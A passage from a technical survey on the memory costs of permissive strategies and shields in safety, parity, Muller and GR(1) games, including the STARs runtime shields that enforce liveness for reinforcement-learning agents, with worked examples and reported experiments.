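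Neider's algorithm avoids the exact problem by learning an automaton step by step and stopping early. The target automaton accepts every action sequence the controller can safely allow. The learning procedure produces a series of growing guesses at this target, and the algorithm stops at the first one that describes a winning strategy. Standard learning procedures explore every action from each new state and tended to reconstruct the whole target, so Neider modified one to treat each action as forbidden until a counterexample shows that the strategy needs it.

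On a specially designed game, the result had 4 states, while the smallest automaton for the full target had 16. On one set of random games, the two averaged about 21.5 and 27 states, so giving up safe actions saved only about a fifth of the states. The learned automata aren't necessarily the smallest, and the true gap may be wider.

Ehlers and Moldovan (2012), in *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games*, measure size differently. They start from the most permissive strategy and look for a positional strategy that visits as few of the controller's positions as possible. Their exact method gives each position a variable with the value 0 or 1 and asks a solver for the smallest sum over the controller's positions, subject to these rules:

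- The initial position has the value 1.
- If one of the controller's positions has the value 1, so does at least one position that a safe action leads to.
- If one of the environment's positions has the value 1, so do all its successors.

One test case is a controller that grants two clients access to a shared resource, but never to both at once. In the largest version of this game, the most permissive strategy can reach 141 of the controller's positions. A strategy that picks safe actions at random reached about 87 on average, and the sparsest strategy reaches 13. A faster method based on repeated linear programming also found a strategy that reaches 13 positions. The exact methods ran out of time on the largest games in the collection.

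The number of positions a strategy visits and the number of memory states it needs don't predict each other. On an elevator game, Neider's learning algorithm produced a machine with 13 states, although the sparsest positional strategy visits 201 positions. On the game with two clients, a machine with two states can alternate between the clients, but the algorithm returned one with 31.

Ehlers and Moldovan report that it is NP-hard even to approximate the number of states of the smallest machine within any polynomial factor, or the number of positions in the sparsest strategy within any constant factor. *Small witnesses, accepting lassos and winning strategies in omega-automata and games* (2011) surveys such problems for all common winning conditions and shows that they all lie in NP.

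### Machines with several allowed outputs

Synthesis tools face the same choice when they turn a strategy into a controller, because the strategy often allows several outputs for the same state and input. In *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines*, Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2022) study how to use this freedom to reduce the number of states in a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its state and its latest input. Minimisation is fast if every output is fixed. They credit Pfleeger with showing that it is NP-complete if some outputs are open.

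Merging states is difficult because states that are compatible in pairs may not be compatible as a group. Suppose three states allow the actions {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Any two of them share an action and may be able to merge, but no action is common to all three. The algorithm has to choose which states to group, and each choice affects which groups their successors can form.

Renkin and colleagues compared three approaches on machines from standard test collections and from the SYNTCOMP synthesis competition:

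| Method | Keeps every allowed output? | Average size, all 634 machines | Average size, the 314 that could shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge states that behave identically | yes | 94% of the original | 88% |
| Narrow one state's outputs to match another's, then merge | no | 83% | 66% |
| Find the smallest machine with a SAT solver | no | 77% | 54% |

About half of the machines were already as small as possible. The others were on average 12 times larger than necessary, but their median was only 1.8 times, so a few very oversized machines account for most of the excess.

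Only the first row applies directly to a maximally permissive shield, because the other two methods remove allowed outputs. Merging states without removing allowed outputs cut the number of states by 6% on average, and full minimisation cut it by 23%. The machines tested were controllers rather than shields, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a shield would save.

More recent tools also fix the outputs as late as possible. SemML 2.0, described by Křetínský and colleagues, first fixes the next state for each state and input, then minimises the machine while its outputs are still open, and picks single outputs only at the end. It produced Mealy machine controllers for 1,391 of the 1,585 SYNTCOMP 2025 benchmarks, against 1,314 for Strix, an earlier winner of the competition, and its machines were smaller on average. When the tool skips exact minimisation and uses only quick methods,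 it solves slightly more benchmarks, but its average quality score for circuits falls from 1.82 to 1.59. The circuits are then roughly 1.7 times larger, since one point on the scale stands for a factor of ten.

Putting off the choice only helps if the solver has kept the simple strategies. In a safety game, the most permissive strategy includes every winning positional strategy, so nothing is lost. In a parity game, as Ehlers and Moldovan point out, the options from the attractor computation may not include the sparsest strategy. For the robot and the service desk, a solver that keeps only the fastest routes excludes every strategy that ignores the visitor's choices, and later minimisation cannot recover them.

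Spot, the library that contains Renkin and colleagues' methods, and SemML are general synthesis tools. I have not checked whether any published shield tool uses these reductions or merges memory contents before solving. A tool for maximally permissive safety shields could merge states with equal residuals without removing any of the agent's allowed actions, but it would have to skip every step that narrows the allowed outputs.

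## Why allowing more behaviour costs memory once liveness is required

A maximally permissive safety shield needs no memory beyond the current position in the product game. With liveness, an action can be harmless each time the agent takes it and still break the specification if the agent keeps taking it forever. The shield therefore has to limit how long the agent can keep taking it, and a longer limit takes more memory because the shield has to count further.

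### A robot that can put off charging

Suppose a robot is either at work or at its charger. At work, it can stay or go to the charger. From the charger, it always returns to work. The specification is a Büchi condition that requires the robot to visit the charger infinitely often.

One memory state is enough to win, because the robot can go to the charger whenever it is at work. But a shield that enforces this strategy never lets the agent stay at work. A shield that allows up to N stays in a row must count them. After i stays it must allow exactly N − i more, so it needs a separate memory state for each count from 0 to N, or N + 1 states in total. For N = 1,000 that is 1,001 states, which take ten bits to store.

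For any N, a shield that allows N + 1 stays is also correct, so there is no most permissive shield. A shield that allowed every stay allowed by at least one correct shield would let the robot stay at work forever.

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz proved in *Permissive strategies* (2002) that the same problem arises in almost every parity game. Their strategies may allow several moves at a position, as a pre-shield does, and a strategy is winning only if every play it allows is winning. Suppose some losing play never leaves the winning region. The controller can follow any finite prefix of this play and then switch to a winning strategy, so for each prefix there is a winning strategy that allows it. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all of these prefixes, and therefore the whole losing play, so it would not be winning. A most permissive winning strategy can therefore exist only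 if every play that stays in the winning region is winning, which makes the game effectively a safety game.

*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) compares strategies by the average number, or total weight, of the moves they block per step. A shield for the charging robot with m memory states can allow at most m − 1 stays in a row. If it allowed m, some memory state would occur twice at work without a visit to the charger, and the agent could repeat that loop forever. If the agent always tries to stay, the shield must therefore block it at least once every m + 1 steps. The average number of blocked moves per step can fall to 1/11 with ten memory states and to 1/101 with a hundred. Only a shield with unlimited memory can reach an average of zero, by allowing one more stay after each visit to the charger than it did after the previous visit.

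### One counter for each odd number

Since no strategy can allow everything, Bernet and colleagues use a weaker requirement. They call a strategy permissive if it allows every play that some positional winning strategy allows.

Even this can require memory. One of their examples has three positions, which we can think of as a left room, a right room and a bomb. From the left room, the robot can go to the right room directly or across the bomb. From the right room, it can stay or go back to the left room. It may step on the bomb only finitely often. One positional winning strategy allows every move except the step onto the bomb, and another allows every move except the return to the left room. A positional strategy that covered both would allow every move, so the robot could cross the bomb forever. Adding one bit of memory to record whether the robot has already crossed prevents this. A strategy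 that allows up to five crossings is also correct, but it needs more memory because it has to count them.

The general construction uses one counter for each odd number p in the parity condition. The counter records how many times the play has visited positions labelled p since it last visited one with a higher label. Its limit is n_p, the number of positions labelled p. This description uses the highest-number convention, whereas Bernet and colleagues use the lowest.

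This limit never excludes a play that a positional winning strategy allows. If a play visits positions labelled p more than n_p times with no higher number in between, it visits one of them twice. The moves between those two visits form a loop whose highest number is p. A positional strategy that allows this loop once also allows it to repeat forever, which loses because p is odd.

The limit also excludes every losing play. If the highest number that recurs is odd, its counter eventually stops resetting and overflows. The parity game therefore becomes a safety game in which each state pairs a position with the counter values, and the controller has to avoid an overflow. The maximally permissive strategy for this safety game is a permissive strategy for the parity game.

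Suppose there are three odd numbers, each on 100 positions. Each counter runs from 0 to 100, so the strategy has

101³ = 1,030,301

memory states. Three 7-bit counters can hold them.

The lists of allowed moves also need less memory than it first appears. In Bernet and colleagues' version, a full counter carries over into the counter for the next higher odd number, like an odometer digit, and only a carry out of the last counter counts as an overflow. The three counters therefore behave like a single large number. If the controller can win from a position with one value, it can also win from there with any smaller value, so the shield only needs to store the largest winning value for each position. It allows a move if the updated counters don't exceed the value stored for the next position. For a game with 10,000 positions, this takes 10,000 values of 21 bits, or about 26 kilobytes. A table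 with an entry for every pair of a position and a counter setting would have about ten billion entries.

With the smallest possible limits, the construction may leave the agent little freedom. The charging robot has one position with an odd number, so the limit is 1, and the resulting strategy doesn't allow any stays. To allow N stays, the designer has to raise the limit to N + 1. Bernet and colleagues note that their approach extends to strategies with a given amount of memory. A strategy with two memory states is positional on a graph with two copies of each position, so doubling each limit is enough to cover all such strategies. In the example with three odd numbers, this increases the memory from 1.03 million states to 201³, or about 8.1 million.

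Bernet and colleagues left open whether a smaller memory would suffice. A memory of size polynomial in the number of positions would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games. Czerwiński, Daviaud and colleagues (2018), in *Universal trees grow inside separating automata*, largely answer the question for memory that reads only the numbers. They replace the counter settings with the leaves of a tree, using a construction by Jurdziński and Lazić. For a game with 300 positions and the numbers 1 to 6, counters that each run to 300 have about 27.3 million settings, while the tree needs at most 171,600 leaves. For n positions and numbers up to d, the size is n^(log d + O(1)), which is slightly more than polynomial. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, which rules out a polynomial size for this kind of memory.

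### Scores for Muller conditions

Positional strategies are often not enough to win a Muller game, so Bernet and colleagues' definition of "permissive" doesn't carry over. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2012) bases a new definition on scores, which McNaughton introduced to track the progress of a play.

The score of a set of positions is the number of times the play has visited the whole set since last visiting a position outside it. Each count requires a new visit to every position in the set. The controller loses exactly when the score of some bad set grows without limit and returns to zero only finitely often.

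Their example has three positions and fits the robot in the corridor between rooms a and b. In the corridor, the robot chooses a room. In a room, a visitor decides at each step whether the robot stays there or returns to the corridor. The robot wins if it visits both rooms infinitely often, or if the visitor keeps it in one room forever. The bad sets are {a, corridor} and {b, corridor}. Here is the start of a play:

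| Robot's position | corridor | a | a | corridor | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of {a, corridor} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Score of {b, corridor} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The visitor raised the score of {a, corridor} to 2 by keeping the robot in room a for one more step. If the robot now went back to a, the visitor could send it straight to the corridor and raise the score to 3.

Fearnley and Zimmermann proved that if a controller can win a Muller game, it can win while keeping every bad set's score at 2 or below. The example shows that a limit of 1 would be too strict. Neider and colleagues therefore build a safety game that tracks the bad sets' scores and the positions visited in the current round. The controller loses this game if any score reaches 3. They call a strategy permissive if it allows every play of every strategy that keeps these scores at 2 or below. The safety game's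 maximally permissive strategy is permissive in this sense.

In the example, the safety game has 19 positions in which no score has reached 3, and the controller can win from 15 of them. All 15 become memory states of the permissive strategy, yet the strategy allows very little. The robot may choose either room the first time it is in the corridor, but after that it must always go to the room it didn't visit last. After merging, three memory states are enough: "no choice yet", "last went to a" and "last went to b". A winning strategy needs only two, so the third state gives the agent one free choice in the entire run. More freedom would require a higher limit on the scores, and more memory to count up to it.

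Neider and colleagues round scores up to reduce the number of states in a controller that only has to win, much as a controller for a safety specification can replace a residual with a smaller one. In the example, this leaves 4 of the 15 states. A permissive strategy can't round up, because it would then block moves that the exact scores allow.

For a Muller game with n ≥ 4 positions, the safety game has at most (n!)³ positions. For n = 3, the sum from which Neider and colleagues derive the bound gives 343, which is more than 6³ = 216. For ten positions the bound is about 4.8 · 10¹⁹, while a latest appearance record needs only 3,628,800 memory states to win. A number up to 4.8 · 10¹⁹ still fits in 66 bits.

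Neider and colleagues generalise the method to any condition for which the designer can find a suitable safety property. Every play with this property must satisfy the original condition, and the controller must be able to enforce the property wherever it can enforce the original condition. The shield is then an ordinary safety shield for the stricter property. For a Büchi condition, the property can be a limit on the time between visits to the goal. For a request-response condition with k pairs on a graph with n positions, it can be a deadline of n · k · 2^(k+1) steps for every response.

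With 20 positions and ten request-response pairs, the deadline is 409,600 steps. A shield that lets the agent use all of this time has to track the age of the oldest open request for each pair. Ten 19-bit clocks can store these ages, but together they have about 10⁵⁶ possible settings. A controller that only has to win needs at most 10,240 memory states.

### Rules for moves instead of counters

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe a set of winning strategies by rules about individual moves. A strategy template combines three kinds of rule:

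- **Never take** this move. (Anand and colleagues call such a move unsafe.)
- **Eventually stop taking** this move. The controller may take it any finite number of times. (They call it co-live.)
- **Keep taking** some move from this group. If the play infinitely often visits a position where a move in the group starts, the controller must take moves from the group infinitely often. (They call the group a live group.)

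A template is winning if every strategy that follows its rules wins. For the charging robot, the template needs only one rule, which is that the robot must keep taking the move from work to the charger. This rule covers every winning strategy, including those that allow 10, 1,000 or an ever-growing number of stays. The template can cover them all because it describes a set of strategies, and no single strategy in the set has to allow every play that the others allow.

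Anand and colleagues compute templates by adding some bookkeeping to the standard algorithms for solving games:

- For a safety game, the algorithm marks every controller's move that leaves the winning region as "never take", which gives the same freedom as a maximally permissive shield.
- For a Büchi game, it also works backwards from the goal. First it adds all positions from which every path leads to the goal. Then it finds the positions where the controller has a move into the set built so far, puts all these moves into one "keep taking" group, and adds the positions to the set. It repeats both steps until the set covers the winning region.
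- For a co-Büchi game, in which the play has to avoid certain positions from some point on, it finds the region where the controller can avoid them forever. It marks moves out of this region as "eventually stop taking". Further out, it does the same with moves that bring the play no closer to the region.

For a parity game, the algorithm follows Zielonka's recursive method and starts with the highest number. If that number is even, the algorithm solves the part of the game where the controller can't force a visit to that number. If the controller wins everywhere in that part, "keep taking" groups that lead towards the highest number complete the template. If the highest number is odd, the algorithm looks for a region where the controller can win without visiting that number. It then adds groups that lead into this region and marks the moves out of it as "eventually stop taking". In all of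 these games, computing a template has the same worst-case running time as solving the game with the standard algorithm.

Outside safety games, a template can miss winning strategies. In an example adapted from Anand and colleagues, a robot in a hall has to charge infinitely often. It can walk to its charger or take a lift, which a visitor sends either to the charger or back to the hall. One winning strategy is to try the lift and walk only if the lift has just brought the robot back to the hall. If the visitor always sends the lift to the charger, the robot never walks. The template rules this strategy out because it requires the robot, which can't rely on the lift, to keep walking from the hall to the charger. Anand and colleagues note that an earlier kind of template by Klein, Baier and Klüppelholz covers all winning strategies but is more complicated and takes longer to compute.

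### Combining templates, and when it fails

You can combine templates for several objectives by putting all their rules together. For the robot that has to visit both rooms a and b infinitely often, one template requires it to keep taking the move from the corridor to a, and the other requires the same for b. The robot can follow both by alternating between the two moves.

Bernet and colleagues' counters can't be combined in this way when they use the smallest limits. For room a, two positions have an odd number, so the limit is 2. A trip from the corridor to b, back to the corridor and on to a uses three visits to odd positions, which is more than the limit allows, so the permissive strategy for a always sends the robot from the corridor to a. The strategy for b always sends it from the corridor to b, so no move from there satisfies both. With a limit of 3, the counters allow just enough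 visits for the robot to alternate between the rooms.

Combined templates can also contradict each other. Anand and colleagues check each position for two kinds of conflict:

- The rules mark every available move as "never take" or "eventually stop taking".
- The position has moves in a "keep taking" group, but other rules mark all of these moves as "never take" or "eventually stop taking".

If there are no conflicts, the combined template is winning wherever each separate template is. A simple strategy can follow it by dropping all the moves marked "never take" or "eventually stop taking" and rotating through the remaining moves at each position. This needs one pointer per position. With 100 positions and two remaining moves at each, the pointers take 100 bits but have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings.

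If there is a conflict, the algorithm adds the requirement that the play visit the affected positions only finitely often, and computes the templates again. This can rule out the only solution. In one of Anand and colleagues' examples, the robot can wait in a hall labelled 0. A second position, say a lift, is labelled 2, and all the others are labelled 1. The robot has to satisfy the parity condition and use the lift only finitely often, and it can do both by waiting in the hall forever. But the template for the parity condition requires it to keep taking moves that lead towards the lift, while the other template requires it to eventually stop taking them. The algorithm therefore excludes the hall and reports that the controller can't win from any position, although it can win from all of them.

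Such failures were rare in experiments by Anand and colleagues, who built more than 1,400 games by adding randomly generated parity conditions to SYNTCOMP benchmarks. Apart from one or two timeouts, their tool found the full winning region every time. When the conditions arrived one by one, it took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for an exact algorithm that restarted after each new condition. But randomly generated conditions may conflict less often than the rules engineers write for one robot, so these results are weak evidence about shields.

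### Templates for games with chance

In *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024) extend templates to games in which some moves are random and the controller must win with probability one. For safety, reachability (visiting a goal at least once), Büchi and co-Büchi conditions, they adapt the algorithms directly. For parity conditions, they use a construction by Chatterjee and colleagues to produce a game without chance, replacing each random position with a small arrangement of ordinary positions where the two players make choices. The algorithm computes a template for that game and discards the rules about the added positions.

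Phalakarn and colleagues also try to use the freedom in "eventually stop taking" rules. The simple strategy never takes the moves these rules cover. Their strategy instead chooses moves at random according to weights, and reduces a move's weight each time the controller takes it. They argue that the controller then has zero probability of taking the move infinitely often.

This argument has a gap. Suppose a robot in a room can either stay there or step onto a bomb that leads back to the room, and the weight on stepping onto the bomb halves each time the robot does so. After k steps onto the bomb, the robot steps onto it again with probability 1/(2ᵏ + 1) at each choice. That probability stays the same until the robot steps onto the bomb again, so with probability one it eventually will. This holds for every k, so the robot steps onto the bomb infinitely often.

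*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026), which covers games where both players move at the same time, gives a condition that avoids this problem. If the controller must eventually stop taking a move, the probabilities of taking it must have a finite sum over all visits to the position. Halving the weight at every visit, whether or not the robot steps on the bomb, satisfies this condition. But the shield then has to count visits without limit, because with finitely many memory states the probabilities can take only finitely many values, so they can't keep falling without reaching zero.

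Randomisation works better for "keep taking" rules. Anand, Baier and colleagues prove that a memoryless random strategy can follow any conflict-free template by giving every remaining move a positive probability. The probabilities may also change over time, as long as they don't fall too quickly. If the charging robot goes to the charger with probability 1/t at its t-th opportunity, the probabilities sum to infinity, so it charges infinitely often with probability one. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the sum is finite and the robot eventually stops charging.

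### The same robot under each method

The charging robot allows a direct comparison of the methods:

| Method | Stays allowed in a row | Memory states for this robot | Size in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional winning strategy | 0 | 1 | 1 for any parity game |
| Counters with the smallest limit | 0 | 1 after merging | the product of (limit + 1) over all odd numbers |
| Counters with limit N + 1 | N | N + 1 after merging | the same product, with higher limits |
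| Scores of at most 2 | 1 | 2 after merging | at most (n!)³ positions in the safety game |
| Strategy template | any finite number | none to store the rules | a list of marked moves |

The template allows the most behaviour and uses the least memory, but it isn't yet a shield. No finite number of stays breaks the rule "keep taking the move to the charger", so the rule doesn't set when the shield must step in. A deterministic shield with m memory states that enforces the rule must still send the robot to the charger after at most m − 1 stays.

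## Shields that enforce liveness while the agent runs

A shield built on a strategy template still needs a rule for when to intervene. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) introduce a Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shield (STARs), which intervenes gradually. Each time the agent could go to the charger but doesn't, the shield makes that move a little more likely at the next chance.

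STARs work with agents that have finished training. They need the agent's probabilities for all the actions it could choose, whereas an ordinary post-shield needs only the chosen action. To compute the template, the engineer has to know which transitions are possible in the environment, but not their probabilities or rewards. The shielded agent satisfies the specification on every run if the template treats the environment as an opponent, and with probability one if the template treats the environment's moves as random.

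### How STARs change the agent's choices

The shield has one counter for each "eventually stop taking" action and one for each "keep taking" group. An action's counter records how often the agent has taken that action. A group's counter goes up by one each time the agent could take an action from the group but takes one outside it, and returns to zero when the agent takes an action from the group.

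Let p(a) be the probability that the agent's policy gives to action a in the current state, and let c be the value of the counter for a or its group. The shield gives each action a weight w(a), which depends on a number γ called the enforcement parameter:

- for a "never take" action, w(a) = 0;
- for an "eventually stop taking" action, w(a) = p(a) − γ · c;
- for an action in a "keep taking" group, w(a) = p(a) + γ · c;
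- for any other action, w(a) = p(a).

The shield then sets negative weights to zero and divides all weights by their sum to get probabilities. It sets every probability at or below a threshold θ to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and samples an action from the resulting distribution.

Suppose the charging robot's policy stays at work with probability 0.99 and goes to the charger with probability 0.01, and let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After ten stays in a row, the weight for going is 0.01 + 0.1 · 10 = 1.01 and the weight for staying is still 0.99. The weights sum to 2, so the robot now goes to the charger with probability 1.01/2 = 0.505.

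An operator can change γ during the run, for example by raising it when the battery is low. Values near 1 make the shield intervene strongly after a few missed chances, while values near 0 leave the policy almost unchanged for a long time.

The formula fails if the policy gives probability 1 to a "never take" action, because every other action then has probability 0. Anand and colleagues solve this by first adding a small amount to every action's probability. The threshold θ must also suit the number of actions. If θ = 0.05 and there are twenty equally likely actions, each has probability 0.05 and the shield would remove them all.

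If the shield subtracts a fixed amount from the weight of an "eventually stop taking" action each time the agent takes it, the weight reaches zero after finitely many uses. This avoids the gap in Phalakarn and colleagues' argument about random strategies.

### How far the counters have to count

With γ = 0.1, an "eventually stop taking" counter can't go above 10. The policy gives the action a probability below 1, so after ten uses the weight is negative and the shield blocks the action for the rest of the run.

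For a "keep taking" group, consider an action outside the group after c missed chances. Its probability is at most 1/(1 + γ · c), which falls to the threshold θ when

c = (1/θ − 1)/γ

With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, this is 19/0.1 = 190. After 190 missed chances, the shield removes every action outside the group, so the agent must take one from the group, which resets the counter to zero.

Both formulas come from the proofs in a longer version of the paper, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), *Follow the STARs*. The numbers 10 and 190, and those in the table below, don't appear in either version. They follow from putting values into the formulas, under three assumptions:

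- γ and θ stay fixed.
- The policy gives every action a positive probability.
- No state has actions from more than one "keep taking" group.

According to Anand and colleagues, templates for a single parity condition satisfy the last assumption. Combined templates may not satisfy it, as with the robot in the corridor that must keep going to both room a and room b. Anand and colleagues' proof that the agent follows every rule still works in this case, but it gives no explicit limit for the counters.

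The table shows the charging robot with θ = 0.05. The averages are for the policy that stays with probability 0.99, and the limits hold for every policy.

| γ | Most uses of an "eventually stop taking" action | Most stays in a row | Average stays between charges | Bits for a "keep taking" counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 190 | 4.2 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,900 | 13 | 11 |
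| No shield | no limit | no limit | 99 | none |

A shield that allows up to 190 stays in a row and still guarantees charging on every run needs at least 191 memory states, and the counter has exactly 191 values. The robot hardly ever reaches most of them. With γ = 0.1, only about three in every million charges come after 20 or more stays in a row. The shield needs the higher values because the guarantee covers every run, however unlikely. If charging with probability one were enough, the shield could choose at random with fixed probabilities and would need no counter.

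STARs are therefore finite-state shields, and their counters take very little memory. With 100 "eventually stop taking" actions and 100 "keep taking" groups, the counters have about 10³³² possible settings but fit in 150 bytes. The shield also has to store the template's list of marked moves and run the specification automaton to track its position in the game. For ten strong-fairness rules, that automaton can have 3,628,800 states, and building it may be a greater burden than storing the counters.

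### Long delays and small interference

The limit of 190 applies to each "keep taking" group separately, and the delays multiply when the goal is several steps away. Suppose the robot is three cells from its charger, and at each cell it can either move one cell closer or go back to the farthest cell. The template has one group for each cell. The robot may turn back from the nearest cell 190 times before it has to go on to the charger, so it may visit that cell 191 times. Each of those visits may take 191 visits to the middle cell, and each visit to the middle cell may take 191 visits to the farthest cell. In the worst case, the robot visits the farthest cell 191³ times, or about 7 million, before it charges.

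Anand and colleagues' lower bound on how often the agent visits its goal also shrinks exponentially with the number of groups on the way. Such delays are extremely unlikely at γ = 0.1, but a designer who needs a firm deadline should write it into the specification as a safety rule.

A smaller γ makes the shield interfere less. Anand and colleagues prove that for any history length and any margin ε, γ and θ can be chosen so that every history of that length that could still lead to a good run is at most ε less likely with the shield than without it. But a smaller γ also requires more memory. Under the formula for the counter limit, dividing γ by ten multiplies the limit by ten, and the number of memory states grows without bound as γ approaches zero.

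The "eventually stop taking" counters never return to zero, but lowering γ during the run can make a blocked action available again. After ten uses, γ = 0.1 subtracts 1 from the action's probability, while γ = 0.01 subtracts only 0.1. The proofs assume a fixed γ. If an operator kept lowering it forever, the agent could take the action infinitely often.

Anand and colleagues also prove that a shielded agent can come as close as desired to the original policy's reward. For discounted rewards, this requires the specification to be winnable from every state. For average rewards, the environment must also allow the agent to keep alternating between collecting rewards and satisfying the specification.

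They point out that in the second case, a policy that gives every action a positive probability already satisfies the specification with probability one, because it eventually visits every state. But it may reach the goal very rarely. In these environments, the practical benefit of STARs is that the agent reaches its goal more often, and the designer can tune how often through γ.

### Grid worlds, kitchens and a lunar lander

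Anand and colleagues tested this benefit on 383 random grid worlds. The grids ranged from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells, and each had a rewarding region and a separate goal region that the robot had to keep visiting. The two regions were close together in 194 grids and far apart in 189. The researchers first computed a policy that maximised the average reward without accounting for the goal, then ran the robot with the shield for 100,000 steps on each grid.

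Raising γ made the robot visit the goal more often and collect less reward, and both effects were stronger when the regions were far apart. The baseline was a "naive" method that makes the policy more random. For a similar reward, the robot visited the goal much more often with STARs, because they push it towards the goal, while extra randomness sends it in all directions. The naive method could not raise the frequency of visits above a very low level, even when it reduced the reward.

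Anand and colleagues tested how large a game the method can handle using Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook soups together. The shield had to ensure that the agents kept making soups that met an extra recipe requirement. Listing all the kitchen's states and actions produced games with between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing the template, which happens once before the agents start work, took up to about an hour. Anand and colleagues report computation times but not the storage size of the shields. They expect that grouping states with similar shielding needs would make the method scale further.

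LunarLander is a simulated spacecraft that steers with thrusters. Anand and colleagues made the environment taller and placed the landing pad at random. They trained a policy to touch down safely anywhere, and then added a shield to steer it to the pad. The table gives the results for 200 runs each:

| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
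| Safety shield that forbids leaving the area or landing off the pad | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield can block moves that lead away from the pad, but it doesn't make the lander approach. STARs do, which explains why the lander reached the pad more often and sooner. The 87% figure is for a well-chosen γ, and a poorly chosen value may do worse.

This result comes with no guarantee, because the proofs cover only environments that behave like the shield's model, and the lander doesn't. In 13% of the runs it failed to land on the pad. The lander's state has eight continuous dimensions, but the model is a 60 × 60 grid that includes only its horizontal and vertical position. The model also assumes that each action moves the lander exactly one cell down, right, left or up, but a lander that is falling fast keeps falling whatever the thrusters do.

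A more cautious abstraction would not be enough to fix this. An abstraction that allows too much only makes a safety shield stricter, but it can make a liveness goal unreachable. Suppose a water tank gains half a litre every second. A model in whole litres has to allow the level to stay the same for a second, since it sometimes does. But the model doesn't record how long the level has been the same, so it also allows the level never to change. No controller can then guarantee that the tank ever fills, although the real tank always does. Anand and colleagues conclude that liveness shields need abstractions that bound the environment's behaviour from both sides, and leave this to future work.

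### Putting a price on interference

The closest earlier work, according to Anand and colleagues, is a 2019 method by Avni and colleagues. It treats both interference and bad behaviour as costs and looks for the cheapest combination. One automaton assigns a cost to each step of the environment's behaviour, such as the length of the longest queue at a road junction. Another assigns a cost to each correction, for example 1 whenever the shield changes the controller's command. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance, and the shield minimises the expected long-run average of

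λ · (interference cost) + (1 − λ) · (behaviour cost)

To compute the shield, Avni and colleagues solve a game in which the learned controller is the opponent, the shield chooses whether to change each command, and the environment moves at random. The shield has an optimal positional strategy in this game, so its memory consists only of the states of the two cost automata. Adding the costs together helps keep the memory finite, because controlling two long-run averages separately can require infinite memory.

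In the traffic-light experiments, the cost automata were so simple that the shield needed no memory beyond the queue lengths it observed. It was a table with 2,592 entries (6⁴ · 2), one for each combination of the four queue lengths, which had six possible values each, and the two possible commands. The table took about 60 kilobytes, while the learned controller took about 3 megabytes.

Even without memory, this shield could free a stuck controller. In one simulation, the controller left the main road's light red from about halfway through the run, and traffic in the city came to a standstill. With the shield, traffic kept flowing after only 20 corrections. The shield was built to balance the queues and had no rule that every direction eventually gets a green light, but the growing queue at the red light served the same purpose as a STARs counter. The charging robot has nothing comparable,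 because its position at work looks the same however many times it has stayed there.

Costs also don't express liveness exactly. Suppose each step away from the charger costs 1. A robot that never charges has an average cost of 1, but so does one that charges infinitely often, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the penalty for interference is high enough, the shield with the lowest total cost never overrides the controller. In Avni and colleagues' first experiment, the shield stopped intervening once λ reached about 0.5. This can't happen with STARs, since any positive γ eventually forces the agent to follow the rules. Anand and colleagues add that the earlier method fixes the balance in advance and can't take on new specifications during the run. They couldn't compare the two methods in experiments because the earlier tool was not publicly available.

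### GR(1) shields and the memory for cycling through goals

Another approach restricts the specification to a form that is easier to solve. In *Generalized Reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1), the system has to achieve its goals only if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, write the central condition as

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

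where GF means "infinitely often". For example, if each of m doors opens infinitely often, the robot must visit each of n rooms infinitely often. Synthesis takes a number of steps quadratic in the number of states, where each step can process a whole set of states at once.

A GR(1) controller pursues its goals one at a time and uses its memory to store which goal is next. While pursuing room 3, the robot moves closer whenever it can. If the environment can block its progress, the robot waits in positions where the blocking keeps some door closed. If the blocking lasts forever, an assumption fails and the robot wins anyway. Once the robot reaches room 3, the stored goal changes to room 4, and after the last room it returns to the first.

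The pointer has n values, and by the tree rule of Dziembowski and colleagues, n is also the exact memory requirement. The set of all colours is good and has n bad children, each of which lacks one goal. Below each child, every largest good set lacks an assumption and is a leaf. Each child therefore gets the number 1, and their sum is n. The number of assumptions doesn't affect the result.

If a tool first translates the condition into a parity automaton, the smallest deterministic one has m · n states, because the tree has m · n leaves. With ten assumptions and ten goals, that is 100 states instead of 10.

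*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses GR(1) specifications for a shield but leaves out the pointer. The shield allows every action that obeys the safety rules and stays in the winning region. The agent can therefore still achieve all its goals from every state it reaches, but Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the shield never makes it do so. For the charging robot, both positions are winning, so the shield would let it stay at work forever. It would only stop the robot from entering a place from which it could no longer reach the charger.

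This is a safety shield for the rule "never leave the winning region", so it needs no memory beyond the game position. Adding the pointer and following the usual strategy would enforce the goals, but the agent could no longer choose its own route.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* points out that synthesised controllers often satisfy a specification by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. For example, a robot that has to visit the rooms only if the doors keep opening could hold a door shut. The winning region includes positions where the robot can win only this way, so a shield based on that region can let the agent enter them. The paper gives a GR(1) algorithm whose controllers always leave the environment able to meet its liveness assumptions.

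### Repairing a specification during the run

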